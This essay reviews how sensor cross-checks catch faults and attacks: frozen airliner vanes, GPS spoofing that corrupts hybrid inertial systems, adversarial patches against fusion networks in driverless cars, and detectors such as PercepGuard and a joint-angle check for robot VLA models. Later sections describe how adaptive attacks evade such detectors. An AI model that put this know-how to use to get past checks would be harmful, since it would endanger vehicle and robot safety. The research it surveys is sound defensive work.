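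The synthetic angle avoids much of this problem because lift depends on the air. Raab and Fezans calculated it with a model of the A320's lift, which they fitted to more than 360 test manoeuvres. But the calculation also needs the airspeed, which comes from pressure sensors on the outside of the aircraft. Ice that blocks the vanes may also block these sensors, which would make the synthetic angle unreliable when it is needed to detect the blocked vanes.

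The rate check tests whether a vane stays still while the aircraft pitches, so it cannot detect a frozen vane in perfectly steady flight, when the angle should not be changing.

Raab and Fezans tested the three checks on recordings from a real A320 with working vanes, including deliberately violent manoeuvres, to find out when the checks would raise false alarms. The positions of the sensors turned out to matter. The vanes sit almost 10 m ahead of the accelerometers they used, and in one manoeuvre the rapid pitching alone made the angles at the two places differ by about one degree. Most earlier studies had used simulated flights, often with no wind or only constant wind, which makes such a check look better than it would be in service.

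The inertial system is therefore a valuable check on the vanes because it has different weaknesses. That value depends on its being separate, and in many airliners it no longer is entirely, because it takes corrections from GPS.

### False GPS signals inside other systems

Since September 2023, airliners near conflict zones have regularly received counterfeit GPS signals. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), from an industry working group, reports an average of 300 affected flights a day in January 2024 and around 1,500 a day by August. It counts 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024. These figures come from the positions that aircraft broadcast, which do not reveal every case of spoofing, so the true numbers may be higher.

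Almost all of these signals come from military units, which mainly use them against drones. OPSGROUP found no evidence that anyone was deliberately targeting civil aircraft. Airliners pick up the signals because they are within range. A second or third GPS unit on board does not help, just as the two spares on Rosco Poplar would not have helped.

A jammed receiver stops supplying a position, whereas a spoofed one can pass a false position to the systems that use it. OPSGROUP's totals count spoofed flights, but jamming and spoofing often occur together. In the Black Sea area, for example, jamming frequently comes first. This is partly why the working group could match only 17,000 of the 41,000 flights to a last known position before the spoofing.

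Many systems in a modern aircraft depend on GPS, including the flight management system, the clock, the ground-proximity warning, the data link to air traffic controllers and the position broadcasts that controllers and other aircraft receive. Even the weather radar can be affected, although it sends out its own radio beam and would seem to have no need of satellites. A crew may mistake simultaneous faults in these systems for separate failures.

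The most serious problem for cross-checking is that the inertial system may itself depend on GPS. Many airliners use GPS to correct their inertial positions, in what OPSGROUP calls a hybrid inertial reference system. If the filter accepts a false GPS position, the inertial estimate shifts towards it. A pilot who then compares the two finds that they agree, as the second mate on Rosco Poplar did. An aircraft that also keeps a purely inertial position, without GPS corrections, still has an independent position to compare with GPS. Honeywell's monitor, described earlier, is designed to detect the false signals before they affect the combined estimate.

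In the first wave of incidents, around Baghdad in September 2023, crews reported apparent failures of their inertial systems, and some aircraft could no longer navigate on their own, so controllers had to give them headings. The combined position had failed, but the inertial sensors themselves had probably not broken, since spoofing has no effect on how a gyroscope or accelerometer works.

A false position can also enter the inertial system before take-off. OPSGROUP reports frequent spoofing of aircraft on the ground at Beirut and problems aligning their inertial systems there. If the starting position is wrong, the error remains in the inertial position after the aircraft flies out of range of the spoofing transmitter.

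Ground-proximity warnings depend on position in a similar way. Modern systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, so they can warn of a mountain ahead before the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, detects rising ground. If the position is false, the system looks up the wrong terrain and may give a false warning or fail to warn of real high ground.

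Spoofing can keep affecting a satellite receiver after the false signal is gone. The receiver stores the orbital data that satellites broadcast, and if a spoofer's signal carries false data, the receiver can go on calculating wrong positions from genuine signals, even hours after it seems to have recovered. OPSGROUP advises that only a complete reset makes a receiver trustworthy again, and some units had to go back to the manufacturer. A crew that regains a GPS position after leaving a spoofed area therefore cannot treat it as fresh evidence that the inertial position is wrong.

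Some false GPS positions are easy to spot. OPSGROUP reproduces a cockpit display from an A320 cruising over Iraq on which GPS gave a false position and a ground speed of zero, which is impossible for an airliner in flight. The check worked because the flight management system had not adopted the false position and still had the correct one. Other false positions move in circles or imitate realistic flight paths, and the effects vary between aircraft types.

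Spoofing can also give many aircraft the same false position. In the eastern Mediterranean, spoofed receivers on different flights mostly placed their aircraft at Beirut's airport until late August 2024, when the false location changed to Amman's airport. These aircraft's position broadcasts cannot confirm one another, just as Rosco Poplar's AIS broadcast could not confirm its chart display. Ground radar can still locate the aircraft because it measures their positions independently.

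In August 2024, Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig in the Black Sea that, according to the Ukrainian navy, Russian forces were using to spoof ships. Spoofing in the area fell significantly afterwards, and aviation data showed the drop even though the signals were meant for ships. The rig had been a common cause of false readings for all receivers within range, on ships and aircraft alike.

Whether two sensors are independent also depends on what might go wrong with them. Advanced RAIM can use Galileo to detect a failure of the whole GPS system because the two have separate satellites, clocks and control centres. That separation gives much less protection against a transmitter on the ground. OPSGROUP expects that using more satellite systems and frequencies would protect aircraft only briefly, until the transmitters' operators targeted those too.

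Inertial checks on frozen vanes can also depend on GPS. Lima Lopes and colleagues found that the physical model researchers most often use to check air sensors takes its accelerations from the inertial system and its ground speed from GPS. Ice on the nose doesn't affect those inputs, but near a spoofing transmitter the check would compare a healthy vane's reading with an estimate based on a false ground speed, and might reject the vane.

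## Neural networks that combine sensors, and separate checks on them

Altimeters, satellite receivers and vanes all produce numbers, so a computer can subtract one reading from another. A camera and a lidar are harder to compare, because one produces a grid of coloured pixels and the other a cloud of points. Software has to find the cars and pedestrians in both before it can test whether they agree. Many current systems skip that test and merge the data inside one neural network.

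### Where the data meet

Suppose a driverless vehicle is following a car 40 m ahead. Some pixels in its camera image show the rear of that car, and some points in its lidar cloud lie on the same surface. Designers can combine these data at an early, middle or late stage of processing.

Early fusion combines the sensors' raw data. Software uses the known positions of the camera and lidar to calculate which pixel each lidar point falls on, and adds the measured distance to that pixel. One network then detects cars in the combined data. Khan and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computing power and very precise calibration.

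In intermediate fusion, each sensor has its own network, which turns the image or point cloud into features, lists of numbers that summarise what is at each place. A further stage merges the two sets of features, often on a shared map of the road seen from above. The last part of the network uses the merged features to place a box around the car. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that most contemporary models combine features this way because it performs best.

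In late fusion, two complete detectors work separately. One draws a box around the car in the image, and the other draws a three-dimensional box around it in the point cloud. Software projects the lidar's box onto the image and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 80 high, and one lies 10 pixels to the side of the other, they share 7,200 of the 8,800 pixels they cover, a ratio of 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5, the software treats them as the same car.

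Only late fusion produces separate detections from the camera and the lidar that software can compare. If something hides a car from the camera's detector, the lidar's detection has no match. A rule written by the vehicle's designers then determines whether the system keeps the lidar's detection, discards it or raises an alarm. Early and intermediate fusion produce only one set of detections, so a conflict between the sensors leaves no visible mismatch.

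### Why a fusion network is not a cross-check

A satellite receiver calculates a position and then runs the residual test on it. A fusion network outputs a list of objects with confidence scores but runs no equivalent test, so its output doesn't show when the sensors conflict.

Training does not teach the network to check whether its sensors agree. It adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the network's boxes and the correct ones. The sensors nearly always agree in recordings of ordinary driving, so the training data contains few conflicts, and the network is not rewarded for reporting them. It ends up with whatever balance between the sensors gives the best boxes on ordinary data, even if that means relying almost entirely on one of them.

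Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead by taking 90% of the camera's estimate and 10% of the radar's. When both estimates are 40 m, the network's answer is 40 m. If an attack moves the camera's estimate to 60 m, the answer becomes 58 m and the network gives no warning, whereas a consistency check comparing the two estimates would find a 20 m gap. If the attack moves the radar's estimate to 60 m instead, the answer is 42 m. Someone who tested only the radar attack might conclude that fusion protects the car, when the error is small only because the network hardly uses the radar. Real networks do not apply fixed percentages, but they can depend mostly on one sensor in a similar way.

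### What happens when one sensor is wrong

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five published networks that combine a camera with radar. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to everything in the image. They used test data from nuScenes, a public collection of real driving recordings.

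The researchers altered one sensor's data at a time and left the other's intact. They applied seven kinds of blur and a lens distortion to the front camera's images. For radar, they made the distances wrong, added false points or removed genuine ones. None of these attacks required knowledge of the network's internals or aimed to cause a particular mistake.

The table gives the results for the strongest vertical motion blur and for two of the radar attacks. The detection score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network misses objects or reports ones that are not there. For the distance networks, the figures are changes in average error. RC-PDA has two sets of camera results.

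| Network | Measure | Blurred camera images | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection score | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN | Detection score | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA | Distance error | +116% and +175% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN | Distance error | +333% | +17% | +2% |

The weakest blur setting increased Cam&mmWave's average error by 251%, and the middle setting was almost as harmful as the strongest. The detection scores levelled off at about three quarters of their normal values. Only the front camera's images were blurred, so objects in the other cameras' views may account for much of the remaining scores.

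Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the sensors to the design of the networks. Camera images are dense and radar data sparse, so the networks depend mainly on the camera. The detection networks commonly use the image to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This removes most false radar points, but if blur keeps the network from proposing a car from the image, the network may also discard the car's genuine radar echo.

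The radar attacks therefore failed partly because the networks make little use of radar, which also means they have little other data to check a false camera image against. The two kinds of attack differ in strength, so the columns do not show that radar is inherently safer. An attack designed for a particular network might do more damage than random missing points.

An attacker does not need to reach the sensor a network relies on most. In networks that combine a camera with lidar, the lidar usually contributes more because it measures shape and distance directly, but Cheng and colleagues attacked six such networks through the camera alone. They designed printed patches with full knowledge of each network and tested them mainly on nuScenes recordings, adding the patches to the images and leaving the lidar data unchanged.

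A patch on the target object cut the networks' average confidence that the object was there from 0.73 to 0.16, although the lidar still measured the object correctly. The drop ranged from 69% to 89% across the six networks, compared with 90% for a network that used only cameras, so the lidar gave little protection in this test. Detection of the other objects in the scene hardly changed.

Patches on the road reduced one network's detection score from 0.82 to 0.35 and another's from 0.89 to 0.55, but had almost no effect on the other four. The design of a fusion network can thus greatly affect how well one type of attack works but make little difference to another.

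In a partly physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed three volunteers with and without a patch, then replaced the front camera's images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs. They kept the original lidar data, which contained pedestrians in similar positions. The patch lowered the average detection score from 0.67 to 0.22. The test did not involve driving a car towards a pedestrian, so it does not show how a complete vehicle would react.

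Closed-loop simulation, in which each decision affects what the sensors measure next, comes closer to that. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. They disturbed only the camera images, by blurring them, distorting them as electromagnetic interference would, or adding nonexistent objects. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

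Transfuser scored 100 without an attack, 36 when about two of the 20 frames each second were blurred, and 0.13 when every frame was blurred. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack, 70 with occasional blur, and 1.5 when every frame was blurred. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses overall to its separate controller, which applies safety limits to the planned movements.

Each score comes from a single route of 1.13 km, and some are erratic. Interfuser scored 100 under one form of severe interference, but lower without any attack, when it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Small differences between the scores therefore mean little, but a fall to almost zero is much harder to attribute to chance.

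### Training for a bad sensor

One remedy is to corrupt the data from one sensor during training but keep the correct answer, so the network has to learn to get that answer from the other sensors. Cheng and colleagues point out that an earlier study of this problem, by Kim and Ghosh in 2019, mainly used random noise. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, because an attacker chooses the alteration that misleads the network most.

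Adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading examples, prepares a network better. Zhou and colleagues note that it is resource-intensive and that the network can still fail against new kinds of attack. They propose training on clean data, data with a corrupted camera or radar, and data with one sensor missing, so that the network learns to estimate how reliable each sensor is. They say tests should then include corruptions absent from the training data. They have not yet built this system.

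*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is designed to give a guarantee that does not depend on which attacks the designers tried. It runs the network 100 times, each time on a new small random sample of the data from each sensor, and takes the most common answer. If an attacker has changed only a few pixels, most samples contain none of them, so the changed pixels can affect only a minority of the answers.

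Let q be the share of all possible samples that contain no altered data. Let p₁ be the share of samples that produce the winning answer, and p₂ the share that produce the runner-up. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the attack cannot change the winner if

p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2(1 − q)

The factor of two is there because each affected sample may take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

One of the two tests was emotion recognition from video and sound. Each sample contained 5 of the 108 video frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 audio frames. If an attacker alters 8 frames of each kind, about 61% of samples remain clean, so the winning answer needs a lead of at least 78 percentage points to be guaranteed. The method guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the test clips, while the best earlier method guaranteed none. With 10 altered frames of each kind, the new method also guaranteed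 none.

For a particular input, the method guarantees that changing up to a stated number of elements from each sensor cannot alter the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the network. Because the method estimates the vote shares from 100 samples, there is a chance of at most 0.1% that a certificate is wrong. A certified answer can still be incorrect, since the certificate guarantees only that the attack cannot change it. The method also does not detect attacks or identify which sensor is affected.

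The other test, which was closer to driving, used a network that combined a colour image and a distance image, each with 465,750 pixels, to find the drivable part of the road. Each sample kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 distance pixels. The lead p₁ − p₂ can never exceed 1, so q must be at least one half. With these sample sizes, that limits the guarantee to about 35 altered colour pixels, or a square about six pixels wide. A printed patch on a nearby car covers far more pixels, and blur changes the whole image.

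### Comparing separate detections

Another approach leaves the fusion network unchanged and adds a separate check. Khan and colleagues list the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as one of the field's main gaps, although researchers have built several consistency checks for particular cases.

The most direct check compares two estimates of the same quantity. Zhou and colleagues suggest a score for each place where a radar point falls on the camera image:

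e = |d₁ − d₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances estimated from the camera and the radar, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their expected errors. If the camera network estimates that the car is 60 m away with an error of 4 m, and the radar estimates 40 m with an error of 1 m, the score is 4. This means the gap is four times the combined expected error, which suggests that something is wrong.

As with two altimeters, the score does not show which source to believe. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing both sources with the scene a moment earlier. If the car was 41 m away a tenth of a second ago, the radar is the more plausible source. They have not tested either idea.

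A cruder check tests only whether both sensors detect something in the same place. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) examines this check for a harbour that uses cameras and radar to detect hostile uncrewed boats. In digital tests, patches on the hull hid a boat from the camera's network in up to 29% of attempts. The boat would still produce a radar track, so an alarm for any radar track without a camera detection would catch these cases.

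The check won't catch the error if the camera's network detects the boat but mistakes it for a harmless one. None of the 420 patch configurations that Reifschneider tried caused that mistake, but a physical disguise could, because a boat made to look like a fishing boat may fool people as well as software.

*Multi-task* checks run several models on images from a single camera. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an object detector, which draws a box around each object, with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to it. An alteration may cause an error in only one of the models, and the box and the marked pixels then no longer match. An earlier method compared the edges found by two other models, but it was designed for alterations that cover the whole image and may miss local ones, such as patches.

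Both models use the same image, so this check tests the interpretation of the image and not the camera. If both misclassify a cardboard cut-out as a car, the check will miss the error. Lidar or radar might reveal it, since each measures the cut-out differently.

### Comparing frames and overlapping views

Checks on successive lidar frames can find spoofed objects because a real car does not suddenly appear in the middle of an empty road. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts where each object should be from earlier frames and compares the prediction with the network's current detections. On 362 frames with spoofed objects, it identified more than 98% of the false vehicles that had deceived the network, with a recall of 91%.

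*ADoPT* (2023) works with groups of lidar points instead of finished detections. It looks for groups with no counterpart in earlier frames, and it identified fake cars in 97.2% of cases.

The 2021 test used objects that appeared in a single frame. They resemble the sudden jump in a ship's position that an innovation test catches easily. The result provides little evidence about false objects that persist or move into view as a real car would.

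Sahu and colleagues apply the idea to cameras in their detector, also called AD². Transfuser and Interfuser each have three cameras with overlapping views, so part of the car ahead may appear in two of them. The images should be consistent with each other and with those taken a twentieth of a second earlier. AD² is a small neural network that receives both sets of images and classifies the current set as normal or as showing one of the three attacks tried on the driving systems.

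Sahu and colleagues trained it on 11,210 examples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another, of which 1,780 were normal and the rest were attacks. It classified all 4,450 correctly.

If the test examples were independent, zero false alarms in 1,780 would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 0.17%. At that rate, a vehicle that checks 20 frames a second could have a false alarm roughly every 30 seconds. Consecutive frames are not independent, so the alarms would probably come in clusters, but a test of this size cannot rule out a rate that would be a nuisance on the road.

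The more serious limitation is that the detector was trained and tested on the same three attacks. It may have learned to recognise blur, coloured stripes and the marks of added objects without comparing the cameras. CyberDet, an earlier detector designed for image classification, reached 98% accuracy on the same data, which suggests that a network can recognise traces of the attacks directly.

Sahu and colleagues also tried methods that learn only what normal images look like. These could identify the blur but could not reliably separate the other two attacks from normal driving. This was the closest they came to testing unfamiliar attacks, and the results were much worse than for familiar ones. They did not test an attacker who knew about AD². They argue that background noise would make such an attack difficult, because it would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals.

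### Does it move like its label?

A network may correctly locate the car ahead but classify it as a pedestrian, which could make the vehicle brake on a motorway. Cameras and lidar then agree that something is there, and the same object can appear in every frame. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks for this error using the fact that people and cars move differently.

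An object detector draws a box around each object in a camera frame and labels it. PercepGuard checks the label with a second network, which classifies the object only from how the box's position, height and width change over at least five frames (about 0.17 seconds of video). It raises an alarm if the two classifications differ. On BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos, it raised false alarms for about 5% of objects.

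Man and colleagues simulated patches that made the detector classify a car as a person. They tested one attacker who was unaware of PercepGuard and another who knew exactly how it worked and tried to deceive both networks. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. The second version of PercepGuard also used the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to the object. The detection rates are shares of the mislabelled objects.

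| Version of PercepGuard | Attack | Test data | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | Patch, unaware of the check | Real videos | 99.6% to 100% |
| Boxes only | Patch, adaptive | Real videos | 85.7% to 98.7% |
| Boxes only | Any area except the sky, adaptive | Real videos | 42% |
| Boxes and speeds | Patch, adaptive | Simulation | 99.4% |
| Boxes and speeds | Any area except the sky, adaptive | Simulation | 97% |

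The speeds help because the camera cannot measure them. A car ahead that travels at the same speed as the vehicle hardly moves in the picture, and a pedestrian in front of a stationary, waiting vehicle may hardly move either. The shape of the box is then the main clue for telling them apart, and an attacker who can distort the box can remove that clue. If the check also has the vehicle's own speed, for example 30 mph, a pedestrian who stays at a constant distance ahead is implausible.

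PercepGuard still detected 98% of the attacks when the attacker could also falsify the lidar that supplied the relative speed, but detection fell to 85% when the attacker could instead falsify the vehicle's own speed sensor. The vehicle's own speed is independent evidence, while the relative speed adds little to the camera images, in which a car already gets larger as it gets closer.

Man and colleagues also drove one vehicle behind another that displayed misleading images, and PercepGuard detected 43 of the 45 attacks, including all the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks were less stable on the road than in simulation, which made the bounding boxes jump about. The two missed attacks happened while both vehicles were moving at about 2 mph, a normal walking speed, so the car did move like a pedestrian.

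PercepGuard did much worse against a later attack. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on camera systems that follow a moving target, included an attack designed to keep the false object's movement consistent with its label. PercepGuard raised an alarm in only 2.8% of cases, below its normal false-alarm rate of about 5%.

VOGUES, another check in the same study that also examines a person's posture, did better and still raised alarms more often during the attacks than in normal tracking. *FlyTrap* attributes these alarms to flaws in the attacks, which did not deceive the object detector in every frame. Better attacks might therefore trigger fewer alarms.

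### Why known attacks are a weak test

PercepGuard's history fits a pattern that Wang and colleagues describe for defences against adversarial inputs in general. Most defences supported only by experiments have later failed against stronger, adaptive attacks, with adversarial training as the main exception. Wang and colleagues cite, among other papers, one from 2017 in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

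An attacker who does not know about a detector has no reason to avoid triggering it. An alteration that makes a network label a car as a person may also make the car's bounding box jump about, and a detector can learn to notice the jumping. Its success rate then measures how often attacks that were not designed to evade it make the box jump. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an alteration that produces the wrong label without the jumping. If the detector is itself a neural network that uses the same camera, the attacker can try to deceive it too.

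Adaptive tests by a detector's own designers are better evidence, but their results still depend on how hard the designers tried. Man and colleagues included such tests and reported detection rates of 86% or more for patches. The 2.8% in *FlyTrap* came from a different attack on a different type of system. A detection rate from an adaptive test is an estimate for the attacks tested, and somebody else may find a better attack.

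Physical limits still help the defender. An attack that alters every pixel of a stored video may fail on a moving car in changing light, as it did in the road experiments of Man and colleagues. These limits are a reason to test on real vehicles, but a weaker reason to skip adaptive tests, because an attacker's equipment and skill can change after the detector is in service.

Reifschneider's harbour study shows that a check can also be made harder to defeat by taking the second measurement from a sensor that the attacker cannot easily reach. PercepGuard measures movement with the same camera that supplies the label, so one attack can falsify both. Reifschneider also compares label and movement, but measures the movement with radar. If the camera's network labels a boat as a pleasure craft, the check tests whether pleasure craft normally travel that fast and approach the protected site that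 directly.

No public radar recordings of attacks exist for such a test, so Reifschneider took the tracks of ordinary vessels from their position broadcasts, as a substitute for radar, and replaced the last part of each track with a simulated attack. The check on closing speed flagged 94% to 95% of boats labelled as pleasure craft that headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots. A limit on speed alone flagged 12%, because many harmless pleasure craft also travel at such speeds.

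The two checks together raised false alarms for 4.9% of ordinary vessels and 12.3% of pleasure craft. In a busy harbour this could mean many alarms a day, so they are more useful for directing a guard's attention than for triggering a weapon.

Unlike a patch designed to deceive a second network, a disguise cannot change what the radar measures. To avoid the alarm, an attacker has to make the boat move like the vessel it resembles, which slows the approach. The check does not detect a boat that does this throughout. It also assumes that the software has matched each radar track to the right boat in the camera image and that nobody has falsified the radar.

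## Checking a robot's camera against its own joints

On a robot arm, the joint encoders can serve the same purpose as radar in Reifschneider's harbour check. A printed patch on the table can change how a neural network interprets the camera image, but it cannot falsify the joint angles. To do that, an attacker would have to get into the robot's wiring or software.

The joint angles can check the camera only on something that both measure, such as the position of the arm, which is usually in the picture. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Hijack* that a vision-language-action (VLA) model has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement towards an object. They noticed that adversarial patches designed only to cause wrong movements had come to look like robot joints. Even an ordinary picture of a robot arm disrupted the models more than several purpose-built patches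 did. Every task needs the arm, so a patch that confuses the model about the arm tends to work on many tasks and many models.

### From joint angles to an alarm

Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, base a test on this weakness. Their program calculates where the arm should be in the picture, finds where the model's image features place it, and measures the distance between the two.

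The program starts from the manufacturer's three-dimensional model of the wrist, palm and gripper. It picks points on their surfaces and uses the joint angles to calculate where each point is in space. It then projects the points onto the image, using the camera's position, direction and lens properties from an earlier calibration. A VLA divides its image into a grid of small squares. The squares that contain projected points form the expected arm region, which does not depend on what the camera is recording.

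The program makes the second estimate from the features that the model's own image encoder produces for each square. Wang and colleagues had already collected such features from 1,000 attack-free frames per group of tasks and recorded which are typical of the arm and which of the background. A square scores high if its features are close to those typical of the arm and far from those typical of the background. The program converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and in a normal frame nearly all the weight should lie in the expected region.

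The discrepancy between the two estimates is

D = √(Σ πₖdₖ²)

where πₖ is the weight of square k and dₖ is its distance from the nearest square of the expected region, which is zero inside the region. Suppose that 98% of the weight lies in the region and 2% lies two squares away. D is then about 0.3 squares. If a patch six squares away attracts 60% of the weight, D rises to about 4.6.

Wang and colleagues set the alarm threshold without using any attacks. They pasted patches of random noise onto clean images and chose a value that kept the false alarm rate on those images below 5%.

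After an alarm, the program calculates which parts of the image contribute most to the discrepancy, leaving out the region where the arm is expected. It then masks the squares that contribute most, a few at a time, so that the encoder ignores them, and recalculates D after each step. It stops when D falls below the threshold or when it has masked as many squares as the designers allow. The robot then continues operating with the rest of the image.

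Because the comparison takes place outside the network's decision-making, it does not depend on the model having learned to compare its inputs.

### Simulated tests

Wang and colleagues tested two VLA models, OpenVLA and π₀, in LIBERO, a simulator for tabletop tasks. Its four suites vary object positions (Spatial), the objects themselves (Object), the goal within a fixed scene (Goal) and the number of steps (Long). For each attack and suite, they compared 280 clean frames with 280 attacked ones.

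They compared their check with five detectors that use only the camera. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked frame as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores are averages over the four suites, and ranges span the different patch attacks. The "extra arm" is an image of a second robot arm added to the scene.

| Detector | OpenVLA, seven patch attacks | OpenVLA, extra arm | π₀, three patch attacks | π₀, extra arm |
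|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-angle check | 0.990–0.999 | 0.974 | 0.986–0.998 | 0.950 |
| Deep kNN (unusual features) | 0.942–0.994 | 0.781 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.713 |
| Feature Squeezing (unstable predictions) | 0.903–0.932 | 0.533 | 0.566–0.995 | 0.621 |
| ARMOR (unusual attention) | 0.829–0.959 | 0.509 | 0.439–0.921 | 0.477 |
| Jedi (image entropy) | 0.929–0.984 | 0.501 | 0.931–0.985 | 0.497 |
| LGS (sharp local changes) | 0.379–0.931 | 0.502 | 0.765–1.000 | 0.543 |

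The joint angles were not always an advantage against patches. Deep kNN did slightly better on π₀, probably because the patches made for that model look irregular compared with normal images. The extra arm is a more telling test because it looks natural. Detectors that search for oddities find little, and three of them did no better than guessing. The extra arm is still inconsistent with the joint angles, which allow the arm to be in only one place.

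With the threshold fixed in advance, the check flagged 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π₀. The false-alarm rates on clean frames were 1.7% and 0.9%. A false alarm only makes the robot ignore some squares of one image, which is less disruptive than stopping the machine. In attack-free runs, the defence changed the success rate by no more than three percentage points in any suite.

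Wang and colleagues also ran whole tasks, with 100 attempts per suite. OpenVLA succeeded in 53% to 78% of attempts without an attack, but in at most 10%, and usually none, under attack. With the defence, its success rate recovered to 58% to 75% on the three shorter suites and 40% to 51% on the long one. Two of the patches hardly harmed π₀ on some suites, so there was less lost performance to recover.

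The check still worked, without adjustment, when the researchers changed the lighting and background. It also worked when the patch lay close to the arm, where a false arm position differs least from the true one. The lowest score in these tests was 0.90.

A camera knocked out of position also triggers the alarm, because the program then projects the arm onto the wrong squares. With the view rotated by 5 degrees, the check separated shifted frames from normal ones with a score of about 0.95. Wang and colleagues count this as a useful extra, and it is, since a displaced camera also harms a VLA. But a patch and a loose camera bracket trigger the same alarm, and masking part of the image does not correct the camera's position.

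### Attackers who know about the check

An adaptive attack might still evade detection. Wang and colleagues tested two on OpenVLA, both variants of an existing patch attack. One patch had to leave the model's features of the arm undisturbed. The other had to keep the discrepancy D low, which assumes that the attacker knows the whole detection method.

In both cases, when the constraint was weak, the patch still caused failures but the check detected it. When the constraint was strong, the patch was harder to detect but did about as much harm as a patch of random noise. These patches seem to work largely by confusing the model about its arm, so an attacker who avoids doing that loses most of the effect.

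These are good results, but the tests covered one family of attack, one model and one suite, and the defence's designers ran them. PercepGuard also passed its designers' adaptive tests, but a different attack later evaded it.

The method also assumes that the joint readings have not been tampered with. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, point out that attackers can exploit a robot's joint-state inputs as well as its images and instructions. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, found that researchers have published more defences than direct attacks concerning a robot's knowledge of its own state, and that there is no agreed account of what an attacker might do to it. Trusting the joint angles is reasonable if an attacker can only show printed images to the camera, but much less so if the attacker has access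 to the robot's network.

### When the deception concerns an object

The largest gap, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that an attack may change how the model perceives an object but not how it perceives the arm. The joint angles then agree with the image, and the robot reaches accurately for the wrong thing. The researchers consider this a smaller threat because such an attack may need detailed knowledge of the task and its objects, and so may not carry over to other tasks.

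A paper from the same month weakens that argument. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed a patch under an object that the robot had to handle. In simulation, the success rates of five models fell from 93–99% to 24–50%, although the researchers had designed the patch using only one of them. A random pattern in the same place left success at 62–92%, so clutter explains part of the drop but not most of it.

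Liu and colleagues then moved the same patch to the second of two objects in a task. With one version of the patch, 10 of 300 attempts succeeded, and with the other, 7 did. In nearly nine out of ten failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly, so the models could evidently still control the arm, at least until it approached the second object. Liu and colleagues did not test the joint-angle check, and their patch may disturb the arm's features enough to trigger it. But joint angles are a poor reference for failures that occur at whichever object carries the patch. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise disrupted how models identify target objects, in simulation and on real robots.

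A second camera, which many arms already have on the wrist, helps against some patches. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Patch* that flat patches often lose their effect on a moving camera because the changing perspective distorts them, but they also showed that textured three-dimensional objects can stay effective from different viewpoints. Liu and colleagues' patch appeared in both the wrist camera's view and the fixed camera's, and models still failed. A second camera protects much better against interference with one camera's electronics than against a deceptive object or patch on the table.

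Depth would be a more independent source. A depth measurement would show a printed patch as flat and a cup as cup-shaped, whatever was printed on either. It could reveal the error if a model detected a cup on a bare table, but not if the model picked the wrong cup from two of the same shape. The arms in several of these experiments carried cameras that can measure depth, but the models received only colour images.

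Touch could confirm that the gripper has closed on something. The joint readings include the gripper's opening, which also shows whether it has closed on nothing. This evidence comes only after the arm has moved, so it might stop the robot from continuing a failed task but would not prevent a bad reach. Wang and colleagues did not test depth or touch, so both remain undemonstrated ideas for checking objects.

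### Hardening the camera model instead

Other researchers try to make the model itself harder to mislead. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, which used light, sound or electromagnetic interference to disrupt the sensors rather than alter the scene. They then retrained four VLA models on data that included attacked images. Medium-strength blur caused by ultrasound had left OpenVLA with almost no successes in simulation. After retraining, it succeeded in 46% to 67% of attempts on the shorter task suites but only 8% on the long one. When interference cut and misjoined the image, it still succeeded in only 0% to 36% of attempts. Success on clean images fell by about 3% on average.

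The retraining used the same six camera attacks as the test, so the results give little evidence of protection against other camera attacks. The protection may also not extend to other inputs. Guo, Wu and colleagues tested 17 disturbances of images, instructions, actions and surroundings in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, and found that models trained to resist visual disturbances became no more robust to the other kinds.

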